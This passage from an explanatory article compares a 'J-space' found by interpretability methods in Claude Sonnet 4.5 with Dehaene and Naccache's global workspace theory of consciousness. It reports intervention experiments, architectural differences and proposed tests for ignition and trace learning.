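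One parallel is that information has to enter the workspace before a person can report it. To test this in a language model, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that replacing the J-space part with another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was replaced. Some link with reporting was likely because of how the lens works, but the size of the difference is still informative.

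The same holds for silent reasoning, which the lens was not designed to find. In 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping the J-space part of that step changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time.

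People can also deliberately hold a thought in mind while doing something else. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told a model to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when they told the model to concentrate on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

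Perhaps the most interesting parallel concerns self-control. Researchers gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the J-space in earlier layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex helps people and other primates hold back an automatic response.

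### Where the architecture differs

The J-space and the brain's workspace are much less similar in their physical organisation. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to depend on particular neurons with long connections, concentrated in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The J-space consists of directions in the same activations that carry the model's other information, so it has no units of its own.

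In the brain, signals travel back and forth between regions, which keeps a thought active. Within a single step, a transformer such as Claude passes information only forwards, from one layer to the next. This is partly offset because successive layers can carry out different steps of reasoning, and each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. But unlike a resting brain, Claude has no activity between inputs. It can consult any earlier part of a conversation directly, whereas people have to remember it. A conversation also does not change Claude's long-term connections.

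The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory, which is typically estimated at three or four items. About 25 J-space words can be active at once, but the comparison is rough because several words often describe one idea. Later analyses estimate one or two distinct ideas in each layer and around six altogether.

Dehaene and Naccache consider Claude's lack of dedicated neurons largely irrelevant to whether a machine could process information consciously. But they call its lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference, and they cite its lack of a lasting memory of past events as one reason for caution in comparing it with the human mind. All three differences matter when using Claude to learn how the brain works. The same function can run on very different machinery, so finding a workspace in Claude cannot show which neurons maintain one in people, or how they do it.

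### Experiments that could separate them

In people, information enters the workspace abruptly. A faint image produces brief activity that soon fades, while a slightly stronger one sets off a sudden, widespread and lasting response, called ignition, about a quarter of a second later. The original evidence about Claude did not include ignition, which Dehaene and Naccache regard as an important gap. They propose showing a model the same image at many levels of contrast. Activity in the early layers should rise steadily with contrast. If the J-space works like the human workspace, its activity should stay low and then jump as contrast increases.

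The most revealing image contrast to test is the one at which people see the image half the time. Suppose the J-space activity for the image averages 0.5 at that contrast, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gradual system would give about 0.5 in every run, while a system with ignition would give close to 0 in half the runs and close to 1 in the other half. Both average 0.5, so researchers have to look at individual runs. They would also need to vary the image slightly between runs, since a transformer computes essentially the same activations when given identical input.

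Early results provide some evidence of ignition. When evidence is ambiguous, the first layers represent the ambiguity, and the J-space in later layers soon settles on one interpretation. Competition for space seems weaker than in people, since Claude performs only moderately worse when it holds a concept in mind while doing arithmetic.

Another proposal adapts an experiment on learning. People can learn that one signal predicts another without being aware of it if the two overlap in time, but according to Dehaene and Naccache they need awareness if there is a gap of a second or two. The version for Claude uses lists in which the first word determines the last, so a list that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary tests with the J-space removed, the model could still complete the pair when the words were adjacent but did worse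 when the gap was longer, as the theory predicts.

Even if Claude passed every such test, there would be two possible explanations for its workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of thinking flexibly, which brains and language models reached separately. That would suggest why people have one. But Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which records people reasoning step by step, reporting their thoughts and trying not to say things, so it may have acquired a similar organisation by learning to imitate that writing. Finding the same organisation in a network that learned a demanding task without any human data would be much stronger evidence for a universal solution.
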